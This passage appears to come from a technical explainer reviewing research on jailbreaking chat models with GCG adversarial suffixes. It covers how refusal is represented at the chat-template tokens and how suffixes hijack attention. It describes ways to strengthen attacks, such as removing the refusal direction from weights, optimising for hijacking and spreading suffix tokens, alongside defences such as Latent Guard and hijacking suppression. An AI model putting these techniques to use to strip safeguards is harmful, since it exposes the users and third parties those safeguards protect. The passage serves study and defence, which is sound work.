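GCG still far outperforms AutoPrompt. Tuning GCG's settings removes its disadvantage against TAO-Attack, at least in this test, which used TAO-Attack without its penalties for refusals and harmless continuations. The last row reflects *Claudini*'s main finding that AI agents with access to earlier methods can devise attack algorithms that outperform all of them.

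GCG has generally become less effective as models have changed. Using the same attack and benchmark on both models, Ciosek and colleagues succeeded on 49.4% of requests for Qwen2.5-3B but only 5.0% for the newer Qwen3-4B. Ehghaghi and colleagues report 36% for Qwen3-4B after only ten steps, counting a request as a success if any step produced a reply that a Llama model judged harmful. In their tests, a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training was more vulnerable to GCG, at 67%, but resisted their other two attacks better than the original did.

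In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute falling success rates to model size. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% for a Llama model with 1 billion and 4.0% for gpt-oss-20b. But these models come from three companies, and gpt-oss-20b also reasons before it answers, so size may not be the cause. The Qwen2.5 results are better evidence because those models belong to one family. GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99% at 0.5 billion parameters to 73% at 7 billion.

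Tan and colleagues used a small search, with 100 candidates per step and 200 steps, so a longer one might have done better. Their success rate also depended heavily on how they judged replies. When they counted every reply without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, the rate for the small Qwen model rose from 62.6% to 93.3%, because many replies contained no refusal but still gave the attacker nothing harmful.

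## Where the model decides to refuse

The reply starts from the state at position 27, so by the last layer that state must favour either "Sure" or "I'm sorry". Finding out where the model gathers the information behind that preference requires experiments.

Under the one-way rule, the closing template tokens are the first template tokens that can carry information about the request. In chat training, every reply, including refusals, started right after them, so a model could easily learn to assess the request there. But it could also finish the assessment at position 22 and pass the result to them.

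### The refusal direction

Much of the work on this question builds on Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the states at the closing template tokens. For each of these positions and each layer, they computed

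r = (average state on harmful instructions) − (average state on harmless instructions)

They tested all the resulting directions on other instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal. For the gardening bot, a similar direction would be the average state at position 27 on off-topic requests minus the average there on gardening questions.

To make a model refuse, they added r to the states in the layer it came from. To stop it from refusing, they removed from every state x the part that lies along r. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the new state is

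x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

Suppose a state had only two numbers, x = (2, 6), and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then r̂·x = 6 and x′ = (−1.6, 1.2). The new state has no component along r̂, and its component perpendicular to r̂ is unchanged.

Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Editing the weights can make the removal permanent, which cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters.

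These results don't show where refusal forms, because Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction only at the closing template tokens and then removed it at every position. They also left open whether it represents refusal or something like "harm" or "danger". A single direction may be too simple an explanation. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal.

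### Swapping the states at the closing tokens

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) directly tested where the model decides to refuse in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. Their hypothesis, which they call template-anchored safety alignment, is that the model relies too heavily on the closing template tokens when it decides whether a request is safe. They used six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each harmful instruction with a harmless one of the same token length, so the closing tokens always stood at the same positions.

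They began with attention. A layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. For each head, Leong and colleagues measured how much weight the last template token gave to the user's instruction and how much to the closing template. They then compared the two kinds of request:

shift = (average weight on a region, harmful) − (average weight on it, harmless)

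When the instruction was harmful, many attention heads shifted weight from it to the template. In one head of Llama 3 8B, the last position attended mainly to the word "tea" in a harmless instruction, but to "assistant" in the template when the instruction was harmful.

Llama 2 behaved differently. The average weight on the instruction fell by 0.178, but the weight on the closing template rose by only 0.025. Most of the difference went to the first token of the sequence. Attention heads often put weight on that token when the other tokens hold no useful information, and Leong and colleagues think this happened here too.

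Attention weights show which positions a head attends to, but the information there may not affect the reply. The next experiment therefore used activation patching, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another. The researchers ran a model on a harmful request but replaced some of the value vectors with those from the harmless partner. In the numbered layout, they would replace the values at either positions 13 to 22 or positions 23 to 26. They did not change position 27 because they took their measurement there.

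The measurement, m, was a compliance score. It recorded how far the last-layer state at position 27 pointed in the direction that separates harmless from harmful instructions. The effect of a patch was then

effect = (m with patch − m harmful) / (m harmless − m harmful)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means the state resembled the state after a harmless request. Patching the template values in a few important heads raised the score substantially. Patching the instruction values raised it much less, and in most models the gap remained large as the number of patched heads grew.

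The result suggests that position 27 gets most of its information about harm indirectly, through the template tokens. It doesn't show that the model ignores the request, because the template tokens still had states computed from the harmful request when the values at positions 13 to 22 came from the harmless partner.

The compliance score is also only a proxy, because it comes from a probe (a simple classifier applied to internal states) that had learned to separate harmful from harmless instructions rather than refusals from answers. Leong and colleagues therefore let the patched models write full replies. At each step, they swapped the template values in some of the heads and left the request's values unchanged.

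On HarmBench, this patch produced compliant replies about as often as, or more often than, three ordinary jailbreaks. These were AIM, a role-play prompt; PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request; and AmpleGCG, which uses a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The two Llama 3 models resisted some of these attacks well but complied much more often under the patch. For each model, Leong and colleagues had chosen the share of heads that made the patch most effective, and a chat user could not make such a change.

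In one patched reply, Llama 3 8B began its answer to a request for harmful advice with "A simple math problem!" and then gave the advice. The opening probably came from the harmless instruction whose values Leong and colleagues had copied in, while the rest followed the actual request. The closing tokens therefore seem to have influenced how the reply began more than what it was about.

The model may also use tokens outside the template to decide whether to refuse, as long as they have little meaning of their own and come after the request. In a case study on Gemma 2 2B, Leong and colleagues used a harmful and a harmless prompt that both ended in a quotation mark. In the middle layers, the states at the quotation mark strongly affected refusal, much like those at the template tokens. This is weak evidence because it comes from only one pair of prompts.

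### Taking the closing tokens away

In a simpler test, described in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) deleted the closing tokens, so the reply would start at position 23 in the numbered layout. The table shows the percentage of harmful AdvBench requests that each of three models refused.

| Model | With closing tokens | Without them |
|---|---|---|
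| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0 | 81.3 |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that models may not form a refusal until they have read the closing tokens. However, a model rarely if ever sees a conversation without these tokens in chat training, and without them it may just continue the user's message. The test would count such a continuation as acceptance, because it counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase that way.

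*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) repeated the test on 18 models and used a language model to judge the replies. Refusals fell, but compliance did not rise. Differences in how coherent the replies remained explained 88% of the variation in the drop in refusals.

Removing the closing tokens raised the number of harmful requests that counted as accepted by Llama 3 8B from 39 to 226, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%, or from about 34 replies to about 23. The drop from 96.0% to 58.9% is therefore poor evidence that the closing tokens are where the model decides to refuse.

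### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues also compared the states at the last token of the user's message (position 22 in the layout) with those at the last closing template token (position 27). At each position, they averaged the states separately for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average the states resembled when the model made a mistake, as when Llama 3 refused the harmless question "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?"

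At the last user token, requests mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model refused a harmless request or accepted a harmful one. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model refused them. The researchers concluded that the model represents harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's message and refusal at the end of the template.

Part of this comparison has the same weakness as the deletion test. At the last user token, Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests that the model had accepted in runs without the closing tokens. The model would probably have refused many of these under its normal template, so it is less surprising that they looked like refused requests.

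Mishra and colleagues used the full template throughout and still found a difference between the two positions. They tested 15 models from four developers, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Their main test uses requests on which two models, A and B, disagree. Let π(A) be the probability that A's harm score is higher for a request A refused than for one it answered, and π(B) the same for model B. They then compute

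Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

If both scores depended only on how harmful a request looks, they would rank the requests the same way. Since A refused exactly the requests that B answered, π(B) would equal 1 − π(A), and Π would be zero. A positive Π means each model's score follows its own decisions. Using the probability that a model starts its reply with a typical refusal word as the score, which should follow those decisions closely, gave a Π of 0.45.

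For the harm score, Π was 0.04 at the last user token and 0.23 at the last template token. In roughly the first 40% of the layers, the states at the last template token were as weakly related to the model's own decision as those at the last user token. The relationship grew stronger from the middle layers onward. This is better evidence than the deletion test that the decision forms at the closing tokens, although it is a correlation and doesn't cover the positions between the two tokens measured.

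*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar depth in Llama 3.1 8B by patching, which meant copying in states from a less harmful version of a request. Patching reliably weakened the model's tendency to refuse only below layer 15 of 32, after which the refusal seemed largely settled. In OLMo 3 7B, patching still had an effect at the layer where the experiment measured the model's decision.

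### Testing the difference by changing the states

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether harmfulness and refusal have different effects. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the last user token and a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2 the two directions were nearly unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but adding either one to a harmless request could make a model refuse. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases, and adding the refusal direction did so in up to 100%.

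To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, the researchers designed a reply-inversion test. After each request, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", as if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

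Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the closing template. When they restricted the refusal direction to the earlier tokens in Qwen2, it had almost no effect. This fits the idea that refusal depends on the closing tokens, but adding the two directions to different tokens makes their effects harder to compare.

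Results from other models are mixed. Reblitz-Richardson reports that a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it seemed to reverse 23%, but it reversed none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same strength.

It is also unclear what the harmfulness direction measures. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction explained the readings along such a direction. A reading at position 22 might therefore partly reflect whether a message ends in a full stop or a question mark.

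Still, several groups have found that models represent harmfulness and refusal differently. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers. Husieva and Alvarez studied attacks spread over several messages and found that harmfulness became easier to detect inside the model as the conversation went on. The harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with the direction that separated successful attacks from failed ones, which they used as a stand-in for refusal.

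### Latent Guard

If a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, a monitor could read that representation and raise an alarm. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard. It takes the state h at the last user token in each layer and computes

score = average over layers of [cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)]

A positive score marks the request as harmful. The averages come from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. The monitor does not need a second model.

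Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta. Latent Guard caught between 91% and 100% of prompts that had succeeded with GCG suffixes, about the same as Llama Guard 3. It caught 75.0% of requests that got past Qwen2 through persuasion, while Llama Guard 3 caught only 17.8%. Latent Guard's score also barely changed when the researchers trained the models to comply with harmful requests, using up to 400 examples.

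The monitor did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. With Qwen2, it detected only 21.5% of the sexual content in an OpenAI moderation dataset. Adding about 50 examples of that category raised the figure to 94.1%. A likely reason is that harmfulness directions differ between categories such as hate speech and political campaigning, so a small set of examples doesn't cover them all.

Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on a harder set of 2,248 reworded requests, some harmful and some harmless. To compare it fairly with each model's own refusals, they set Latent Guard's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model refused. The figures are medians over the 15 models.

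| Method | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard at the last user token | 22.5% |
| The same score at the last template token | 43.9% |

As published, Latent Guard caught less than the model's own refusals did. The version at the last template token caught more, but it mostly measured how close the model was to refusing, so a request that the model is fully willing to answer will usually get past this monitor too.

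Some of its advantage also came from how Mishra and colleagues counted refusals, using a list of phrases. In a sample of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial answers or refusals in different words.

### Detaching safety from the template

Leong and colleagues' remedy is to keep checking for harm after the reply has begun. They call it detaching the safety mechanism from the template. It uses a direction d, the average state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, taken at a closing template token in a middle layer. During the reply, the state x at each new position changes as follows:

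if x·d > λ, replace x with x + αd

Here λ is the alarm threshold and α is the strength of the correction. The correction pushes the model towards refusing even if it has already started to comply. The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, in percent.

| Model | Attack | Without detaching | With detaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AIM | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| | AmpleGCG | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| | PAIR | 94.3 | 11.9 |
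| Llama 3 8B | AIM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | AmpleGCG | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| | PAIR | 56.6 | 16.2 |

These reductions are large, especially for suffixes, and fit the idea that the models can recognise harmful content in their own replies but normally make too little use of that ability once they have started replying. However, Leong and colleagues chose the direction and the threshold using replies from successful PAIR and AmpleGCG attacks, so the method was partly tuned to two of the three attacks in the test. They do not report how often it makes a model refuse harmless requests, or how well it works against an attacker who knows about it. They present it as a proof of concept that leaves the learned shortcut in the weights.

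### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model can still change its decision after position 28, before the user sees an answer. Mishra and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, including one with 32 billion parameters, with thinking switched off, so their results don't show what happens when a model reasons first.

Reblitz-Richardson studied three ordinary chat models and one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. In all four, the states at the template token where the assistant's turn begins varied along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions. In the ordinary models, states within the content varied along more than 33. Some narrowness is expected at a token that is the same in every prompt, so the lower figure may not mean that the decision to refuse passes through a narrow channel.

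Later reasoning could also reverse the decision. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that portrayed harmless requests as suspicious, gpt-oss-20b refused all 7. Reasoning that argued the other way made it comply with 6 of 10 requests it normally refused, and with 5 of 10 in a repeat of the experiment. The samples are small, but they show that the state at the closing tokens doesn't always determine the answer.

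*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the reasoning contributes to refusals in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Changing the model's internal states reversed refusals in 39% of cases when the original reasoning stayed in place and in 70% when the researchers removed it. The rate rose to 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under the changed states. The new reasoning alone kept 48% of that effect after the researchers stopped changing the states.

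Reasoning that the model has already produced can protect a refusal from changes elsewhere in the model. But if an attack influences the model before it starts to reason, the reasoning can carry that influence into the answer.

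## How the suffix displaces the request inside the model

An adversarial suffix comes after the request, so it cannot change the request's states. To prevent a refusal at the start of the reply, it must change the information that the closing template tokens at positions 23 to 27 receive.

Arditi and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024, in a small experiment with one suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful requests alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured how closely the model's state at the last closing token aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was strong for the requests alone and with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

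The eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction normally attended to the request. When the adversarial suffix followed the request, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution to refusal dropped sharply. This result is weak evidence about suffixes in general because it comes from one suffix on one small model. The shift in attention may also accompany the jailbreak without causing it.

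### Cutting the link between suffix and template

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, by Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, addresses both problems. The researchers tested their 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B on 741 harmful instructions, a set of 889,200 possible attacks. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, scored the replies by how much real help they gave with the forbidden request. The researchers also checked their findings on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

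They began with successful attacks and blocked the closing template tokens from attending to the suffix, a technique called attention knockout. This replaces the attention score qᵢ·kⱼ / √d with minus infinity whenever i is a closing token and j is a suffix token. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the suffix gets no weight, and the other weights increase proportionally so that they sum to 1. If a head at position 27 gives 0.60 of its weight to the suffix, 0.10 to the request and 0.30 to everything else, then after the knockout it gives 0.25 to the request and 0.75 to everything else.

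Nearly all the successful attacks then failed. This is almost guaranteed for the first word of the reply, because if the block covers every layer, nothing from the suffix can reach position 27. In that case the model starts its reply much as it would if the user had typed only the request, so a model that refuses the plain request should start refusing again.

In a second, more informative version of the test, Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled the reply with a compliant opening and kept the block in place. Most attacks still failed, even though the reply's tokens could attend directly to the suffix and the model no longer had to generate its first words.

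In the gardening example, the bot's reply would already begin "Sure, here is a limerick about cats", but the limerick would not follow. This is surprising because GCG relies on a model's tendency to keep complying once it has started. A likely explanation is that later tokens of the reply also draw on the closing template tokens. With the link cut, the states at those tokens resemble those for a plain harmful request, and they continue to make refusal more likely after the opening. If so, a working suffix would both produce a friendly first sentence and leave the closing tokens in a state that lets the rest of the answer follow.

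### Copying the template's attention outputs

A knockout can show that an attack needs a connection, but not that the connection is enough for the attack to succeed, so the researchers also used activation patching. They patched attention outputs, the vectors that an attention layer adds to each token's state after averaging the values it has gathered. When they replaced the outputs at the closing template tokens of failed attacks with those from a successful attack, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

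The prompt was still that of the failed attack, including its request. The tokens of the reply could attend to that request directly, which is how a model can answer it using template states copied from another run. Leong and colleagues' patches at the template had a similar effect without any suffix. An adversarial suffix seems to produce a comparable change from the user's side of the template, and the attacker needs no access to the model's internal states when sending it.

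The patching experiment shows that copying the right attention outputs at the closing tokens, positions 23 to 27, is usually enough to make the model comply. But these outputs combine information from the suffix, the request, the system prompt and the earlier template tokens, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the suffix. Measuring that requires separating the outputs into the contributions from each source.

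### Attention to the request

The simplest measure is how much weight the request receives. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, ran GCG for 2,000 steps with suffixes of 60 tokens, using 100 AdvBench requests and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For every head in every layer, they took the attention that the last token of the prompt gave to the request and computed

attention rate = (weight on the request with the suffix) / (weight on the request alone)

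In Gemma 2 9B, the median rate fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. At these rates, a head that gave the request 0.40 of its weight without a suffix would give it 0.32 with the starting suffix and 0.12 with the optimised one. The rate also fell in Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

Adding 60 tokens of any kind will usually take some weight from the request, and the drop to 0.8 at the start of the search roughly measures this dilution. The suffix was the same length at the end of the search, so the further drop to 0.3 must come from which tokens the search chose.

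Hu and colleagues also replaced random parts of optimised suffixes with the letter x, masking all of each suffix, then half, a quarter, an eighth and none of it. As more of the optimised text remained, the attacks succeeded more often and the request received less attention. The same pattern appeared with AutoDAN, which searches for persuasive framing text, and with a method that fills the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant. So falling attention isn't unique to suffixes, and it can't by itself explain why gibberish at the end of a message works so well. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports that some successful prefixes leave the request with most of the attention in most layers.

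Another weakness is that attention weights don't measure how much a token contributes to a head's output. A token with a large weight can still add almost nothing if its value vector is short.

### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring contributions instead of weights. The attention output c at a closing template token is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to. Each vector is the value of that token multiplied by its attention weight and converted into the form that the layer adds to the state. Adding up the vectors from one region of the prompt, such as the suffix, gives that region's contribution c_T. The dominance score measures how much of the output this contribution supplies, by comparing it with c as a whole. Scaled so that the scores of all regions add up to one, it is

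D(T) = (c_T · c) / (c · c)

Here is an example with vectors of only two numbers and an output of c = (3, 4), for which c · c = 25:

| Region | Contribution | Contribution · c | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.04 |
| Suffix | (2, 4) | 22 | 0.88 |
| System prompt and template | (0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.08 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 25 | 1.00 |

The request's contribution has a length of 1.12, compared with 5 for the output, but it scores only 0.04 because it points in a direction that barely affects the output. A region can even have a negative score if its contribution works against the output.

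On the real models, GCG suffixes dominated the closing template tokens about 1.5 times as strongly as the other prompts in the comparison, and the request's share nearly vanished. The researchers call this attention hijacking. Some dominance by the last part of a message is normal. For example, if a request ends with "Keep it short", those words ought to affect how the reply begins. GCG suffixes are unusual in how strong the effect is and how little of the request remains.

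The score covers only the attention layers. Between these layers, the model also transforms each state separately, which could amplify a small contribution from the request. A share close to zero therefore doesn't prove that the request has no influence on the decision. The knockout and patching experiments are better evidence of that influence because they changed the model's behaviour.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

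Hijacking may explain why some suffixes are universal. If the closing tokens take in almost nothing from the request, their states will be similar whatever the request is, so a suffix that obtains "Sure" for one request should often obtain it for others. The success of a suffix that lets more of the request reach these tokens would depend more on the particular request.

If this is right, suffixes with higher dominance should work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this across their collection and found a Spearman correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Spearman's method compares rankings. With n suffixes, and d as the difference between a suffix's rank for dominance and its rank for universality, the correlation without ties is

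ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For example, suppose that five suffixes, listed from least to most dominant, rank 2, 1, 5, 3 and 4 for universality. The two rankings differ by 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, so the sum of the squared differences is 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. The more dominant suffixes here tend to be more universal, but the most dominant one isn't the most universal. A correlation of 0.55 is a little weaker.

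Squaring 0.55 gives 0.30, so dominance at this layer accounts for about 30% of the variation in the universality ranks. Much of the rest may depend on what the suffix contributes once it dominates, because a universal suffix has to outweigh the request at the closing tokens and still let the model answer it. The suffix "Never mind, how do I prune roses?" would probably dominate the gardening bot's closing tokens after any request, but it would not make the bot write a limerick.

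The correlation also does not show which property causes the other, if either does. A thorough search might produce suffixes that are both dominant and universal without a causal link between the two. Testing this requires changing a suffix's dominance and checking whether its universality changes too.

### Making the hijacking stronger or weaker

Ben-Tov and colleagues did this in both directions. They first changed the GCG objective so that the search also favoured suffixes with a stronger hold on the closing template tokens. For the same amount of computation, the resulting suffixes worked on more requests. The largest improvement they report is fivefold, though a large factor is easier to reach when the ordinary search produces a weak suffix. Because the researchers chose which property to strengthen, the improvement supports a causal link.

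To weaken the hijacking, the researchers changed the model's computation as it processed the prompt, leaving the suffixes unchanged. Their method, hijacking suppression, finds the strongest contributions from the user's text to the closing tokens and scales them down. It works without identifying which words belong to a suffix. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Model | Without suppression | With suppression |
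|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0 | 23.7 |

Suppression stopped about 84% of the successful attacks on Gemma 2 and 60% of those on Llama 3.1. The attacks that still succeeded on Llama 3.1 may have worked through a different mechanism or through many weaker contributions. An attacker who knew about the method might also search for suffixes that spread their influence this way.

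Suppression also made the models somewhat less useful on ordinary tasks, although the researchers consider the loss minimal. Some loss is to be expected, because in a harmless prompt the strongest contribution to the closing tokens might come from the user's actual request, such as an instruction at the end to answer in French.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* provides separate evidence from similar interventions. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content seems to justify. Common examples are the first token of a sequence, punctuation and the tokens of the chat template. The researchers found that tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered attack success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a 276% increase would take a success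 rate of 10% to 37.6%.

They also found that each sink shifts later states slightly along the refusal direction, and over many layers the shifts add up until little of the refusal signal remains. Sinks are usually seen as places where a head puts unneeded attention. A suffix sink, however, has a large weight and also contributes to later states, and the dominance score is designed to detect this combination.

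Disturbing the suffix tokens therefore weakens the attack in two separate lines of work. Both results come from interventions inside models, and neither shows that hijacking is the only way a suffix works. Because the correlation is only 0.55, other causes may also contribute substantially.

### Whether the model still registers the harm

Even if the request's share at the closing tokens nearly vanishes, the model may still represent the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues compared the harmfulness and refusal signals for prompts that had got past the model with GCG suffixes, persuasion or role-play templates. With suffixes and templates, the refusal signal was generally negative, as it is for a request the model accepts, but the harmfulness signal remained high in some cases. Persuasion, by contrast, sometimes made the harmfulness signal negative too.

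These results can fit together because the model still has access to any information about harm that it computed at the request when it processes the closing tokens, but under hijacking it carries little of that information into them. It can therefore represent the request as harmful at one position and act at another as if the request were acceptable.

Zhao and colleagues read the harmfulness signal at the end of the user's instruction. When a suffix follows the request, that could mean position 18, where the request ends, or position 22, where the suffix ends. The suffix could not have changed the signal at position 18, so finding it intact there would be expected. Finding it intact at position 22 would be more interesting, because information about harm would have passed from the request into the suffix's last token.

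That second possibility would complicate the account of hijacking. The closing tokens attend strongly to the suffix, so they might get the information about harm from it. The suffix would then have to counteract refusal as well as crowd out the request. The shifts along the refusal direction described in the work on attention sinks could be one way it does this.

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) examined the model's state at the last closing token. They had language models write pairs of stories illustrating opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they took the difference between the average states as a direction, which gave them 1,036 directions. They then ran a faster version of GCG on requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench and compared the state at the last closing token with and without the suffix.

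Before the model began its reply, the suffixes had already moved this state towards concepts that the researchers had labelled harmful-content generation, gaming a reward model, and disclosing secrets. In Qwen3-8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher, which is a plausible reading of a message that ends in gibberish.

This can be reconciled with Arditi and colleagues' finding that the state at the last token came to resemble that of a harmless request, because they measured only the refusal direction. A state can lose its refusal signal and still differ from a harmless state in other ways. A shift towards "harmful-content generation" may also reflect what the model is about to write rather than how it has classified the request. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high reading can come from a neighbouring or correlated direction.

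They tested whether the shifts matter by pushing the model's states the other way. On AdvBench, Qwen3-8B's average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.527 to 0.079, while Llama 3.1 8B started lower, at 0.340, and fell to 0.201. Random directions of matched strength lowered the scores only to 0.377 and 0.332, respectively. Steering against the harm-related directions therefore had a much larger effect, although random steering still removed over a quarter of Qwen3-8B's score. Some optimised suffixes seem so fragile that almost any change to the model's states weakens them. Steering against the harm-related directions didn't make the models refuse ordinary requests more often.

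Weakening a few attention heads can also make a model comply without any suffix. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) identified between 8 and 21 heads, out of several hundred, on which refusal seemed to depend. Suppressing them in Llama 2 7B gave an attack success rate of 83.7%, while suppressing 20 random heads gave 10.2% on average, with wide variation between runs. The researchers say that suppressing the identified heads is enough to reproduce jailbreak-like behaviour, but they don't claim that real attacks work only in this way. The result resembles what Arditi and colleagues saw when a suffix drew the attention of eight important heads away from the request.

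There is also some evidence that refusal doesn't depend on a single location in the model. Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, changed the GCG objective so that the search would suppress the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B. Suppressing it across all layers and positions worked better than targeting one layer at one position, and they conclude that refusal is distributed over the model's computation. Another possible explanation is that a broader target guides the search better, since a suffix could suppress the refusal direction at one chosen point while leaving it in place nearby.

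Information about harm may return once the model starts to write. *HARC* tracked three other kinds of attack in Llama 3.1 8B: role-play prompts, requests rewritten by a second model, and requests disguised as code. Before the reply, each attack suppressed the harmfulness signal, the refusal signal or both. During the reply, both signals came back strongly for the role-play and rewritten prompts and more weakly for the code. They came back too late to stop the model, which was already complying.

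The researchers left GCG out of that comparison. The closest result for suffixes comes from the knockout with a prefilled reply, where most attacks failed even though the reply began with a compliant sentence. A model can thus still refuse after a compliant opening, provided the closing template tokens have not absorbed information from the suffix.

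## Whether the end of the message is the best place to attack

GCG normally puts its tokens at the end of the user's message, but the method doesn't require this. The search could instead change tokens before "Write a limerick about cats", producing an adversarial prefix, or tokens between the words of the request. Someone with more access could also write text after the assistant marker, starting at position 28.

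### Before or after the request

*Beyond Suffixes*, by Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, compares prefixes and suffixes found by the same search. The researchers ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests for each of five chat models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for full compliance, counted as a success. They then moved each string to the other end of the message and tried again. In the "either place" columns, a request counts as a success if the string worked at one or both ends. All figures are percentages.

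| Model | Prefix | Prefix, either place | Suffix | Suffix, either place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60 | 61 | 45 | 46 |
| Mistral 7B | 71 | 80 | 94 | 94 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35 | 36 | 40 | 41 |
| Vicuna 7B | 83 | 99 | 91 | 97 |

Prefixes did better on Qwen2.5 and suffixes did better on Mistral. With only 100 requests per model, the differences on the other three models could be due to chance. Averaged over all five models, suffixes succeeded on 56% of requests and prefixes on 52%, so neither position is clearly better.

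The "either place" scores can't be lower than the others, because they allow two attempts. On Vicuna, the success rate rose from 83% with prefixes alone to 99% with a second attempt. If two independent attempts each had an 83% chance on every request, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.17² = 97% of the time. Real requests differ in difficulty, so a second attempt would usually help less. Still, much of the gain may come from the extra attempt rather than the new position. A fairer comparison would also try a second string in the original place.

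One result is harder to explain this way. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 worked against Vicuna at the end of the message on 24 requests. On another 49 requests, they worked only at the front. They therefore succeeded at least twice as often at the front, even though the search had not optimised them for that position.

### Between the words of the request

The limerick request has six tokens, so there are seven places to insert a string, including both ends. *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested every such place in 50 AdvBench requests on Llama 2 7B, with a five-token string and 100 search steps. The end of the message never gave the lowest loss. If each request had 15 tokens and all 16 places were equally good, the end would give the lowest loss in about three of the 50 by chance. This is some evidence that the end isn't the best place, though the searches were short and a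 low loss doesn't guarantee a harmful answer.

In a full attack, they spread the tokens over several places. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Model | All tokens at the end | Tokens spread through the message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52 | 80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 58 | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 82 |
| Vicuna 7B | 80 | 86 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 86 |
| Qwen2.5 | 68 | 68 |

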